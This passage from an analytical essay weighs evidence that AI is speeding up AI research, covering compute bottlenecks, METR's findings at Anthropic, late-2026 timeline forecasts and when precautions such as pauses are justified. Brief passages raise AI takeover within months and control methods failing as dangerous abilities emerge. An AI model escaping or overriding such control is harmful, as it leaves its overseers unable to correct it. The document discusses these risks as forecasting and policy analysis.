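Neither estimate is very reliable. They come from 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't distort the estimates, but a change in the true ratio over time would, especially the second estimate.

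Even if labour can't replace experiments, AI can speed up research for a while. One Anthropic employee told METR that staff used to skip experiments because they lacked programming time. If so, labour was the scarce input, and AI relieved the shortage. Progress would stop speeding up once the chips were always busy, so METR's finding is compatible with a severe compute bottleneck later on.

Kwa uses code output to rule out a different bottleneck, one within the researchers' own work. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half their time, even instant coding would only free enough time to double their other work, and so their useful code. But Anthropic's code output per person rose eightfold. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work were below about 0.5, that rise would require AI to make coding more than 23 times faster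 and researchers to now spend less than 17% of their time on it, both of which Kwa finds implausible. The argument is weaker if much of the new code is padding. It also leaves out chips, so it can't settle whether researchers could manage with fewer experiments.

Those who expect computing power to matter less argue that better researchers, human or AI, can pick experiments more carefully and run them on small models. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* considers expensive experiments, retraining time and diminishing returns as possible bottlenecks, and concludes that none is decisive.

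Small experiments may be misleading, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If better algorithms help mostly at large scale, AI could discover many of them and still have to wait for bigger training runs to benefit from them. But the pattern might also result from the boom in chips. Researchers who expected ever larger models had good reason to look for methods that suit them, and might look for others if computing power stopped growing.

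AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. If a program already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, no discovery can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, with rapid progress until the parts AI can't improve hold back the rest. A compute bottleneck therefore seems likely at some point, but the data can't show whether it would limit progress at twice today's pace or at twenty times.

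### The range of forecasts in late 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts sharply after reading METR's report. Their group, the AI Futures Project, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid self-improvement. They calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, whereas the figure of 1.6 used above compares today's pace with what it would be without AI. They all now think that, unless someone deliberately slows development, 2027 will probably see the arrival of an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

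Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given under 4% to a speed-up this large by November 2026. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Suppose that a forecaster trusted the 4%, and thought METR ten times as likely to report such a figure if it was true as if it wasn't. The forecaster should then put the probability at

$$\frac{4 \times 10}{4 \times 10 + 96} \approx 29\%$$

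Lifland and colleagues instead kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate. That makes sense if they have lost confidence in the 4%, but part of their new forecast still comes from the same model. Their simpler extrapolations don't need the full model, and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. By contrast, Naam, who wrote in September, before METR's report, expects very rapid progress but sees no sign of a sudden explosion.

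Most of the forecasts from November rely on that report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, all of them are probably too early. Many forecasters, however, have underestimated it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. In an August 2025 study, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8%.

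### What carries over from other sciences

An AI researcher can often try a new training method on a small model within hours, and a program scores the result. This makes AI research more like proving theorems or speeding up code, where AI has done best, than like drug discovery, which can require breeding mice and running clinical trials.

Patel thinks AI research may suit AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a solved conjecture mainly for the ideas it leads to, whereas an AI company can use any recipe that trains a better model, even if nobody can explain why it works. Patient search through combinations of known ideas could therefore be very valuable. But the fastest experiments use small models, and checking whether their results hold at full scale can take a very expensive training run.

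A quick score also helps only if it measures what the company wants, and a benchmark score is a proxy for that, like AlphaChip's proxy cost. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising a program, from the broader ones that most jobs require. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster while changing much less in a hospital or a materials laboratory. Slow progress there would therefore not show that the loop is weak.

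Outsiders also know less about AI research than about many drug trials, because AI companies choose which results to publish. Patel cites two of their figures. Anthropic says Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, daily AI use among the top tenth of users on its research staff rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 over the summer.

The OpenAI figure measures an input, and people can spend more on AI without getting more done. The Anthropic figure is closer to what forecasters need, but if AI did that 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate Anthropic's automation figures to predict a fully automated research staff in late 2027. Their forecast assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to automate as the work AI already does, although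 companies presumably start with the easiest tasks.

### How good the evidence should be

Mistakes in other sciences suggest what a claim needs before it can support a forecast:

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Common failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found something new | Specialists search the earlier literature before the announcement | A known result counts as a discovery | The A-Lab's crystals |
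| AI beats existing methods | A comparison with the strongest alternative at equal cost | A weak or badly tuned baseline | AlphaChip |
| A model predicts well | A blind or held-out test on unfamiliar cases | Leakage or near-copies of the training data | Predictions of civil war |
| An AI scientist works reliably | A count of all attempts, with the failures published | Developers show only the successes | Kosmos's seven discoveries |
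| AI saves people time | A randomised comparison, with the measure chosen in advance | Users overestimate their own gains | Programmers who felt faster but were slower |
| AI speeds up a company's research | Outside access to the data, and freedom to publish the reasoning | The company withholds the main evidence | AI's 80% share of Anthropic's acceleration |
| Progress will keep accelerating | Dated forecasts with probabilities, scored afterwards | Forecasters revise the model after each surprise | The 4% forecast for November 2026 |

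"Equal cost" should include failed runs, computing power and the hours experts spend writing instructions. A forecast about self-improving AI usually depends on several of these rows at once. For example, a training method supports such a forecast only if the method is new, beats the best existing one at equal cost, and still works on a full-size model.

Choosing a measure in advance matters most when many are available, as with AI progress. In spring 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discussed the model's jump above trend. Todd thought the jump was probably a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run, and listed five indicators to watch, including whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend. By METR's account, later Claude models did stay above the old trend on Anthropic's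 version of the index. This counts against a fluke, but it doesn't show that AI caused the change. The forecast would have been easier to score if Todd had given a probability for each indicator.

AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be opinions, but they would be directly relevant to whether labour can replace experiments. A better but more expensive test would randomly assign teams different amounts of AI labour and computing power for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes this kind of visibility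 into the automation of AI research its first priority.

### Whether the standard should depend on the decision

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra paraphrases it, the company crosses a threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI. The words "expects" and "plausibly" mean that the company can cross the threshold without proof that AI has accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

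The case for acting on weak evidence rests on the cost of waiting. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above

$$\frac{C}{L}$$

A 2% probability of harm is enough to justify a precaution if the loss it would prevent is 50 times its cost. Evidence also takes time to gather. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and in that time a company progressing at twice its old pace would make about as much progress as it used to make in five months. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* warns that progress might speed up just as dangerous abilities emerge and existing methods for controlling AI stop working. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause or slow down substantially now.

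One objection is that the formula can justify almost any precaution if the loss is large enough, and here both the probability and the loss come from disputed models. A pause would also delay useful products, and a false alarm would make people less likely to heed the next warning. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Outsiders also can't check a threshold based on a company's private forecast, so the company could declare it crossed early for publicity or put off the declaration for years.

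The decision being made should affect how much evidence people require before acting, but not how strong they say the evidence is. Someone who would support a precaution at a 2% probability of harm has no need to claim that the probability is 60%. Letting in outside evaluators and publishing research spending impose little burden and are easy to reverse, so even weak evidence justifies them. An industry-wide pause is far more disruptive and requires either a higher probability of harm or good reason to think the harm would be enormous.

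The burden of proof should also depend on who holds the data. Anthropic may have sound commercial reasons for its redactions, but they prevent outsiders from proving or disproving that its research is accelerating. A company that withholds this evidence can't reasonably treat the lack of public proof as a reason to carry on.
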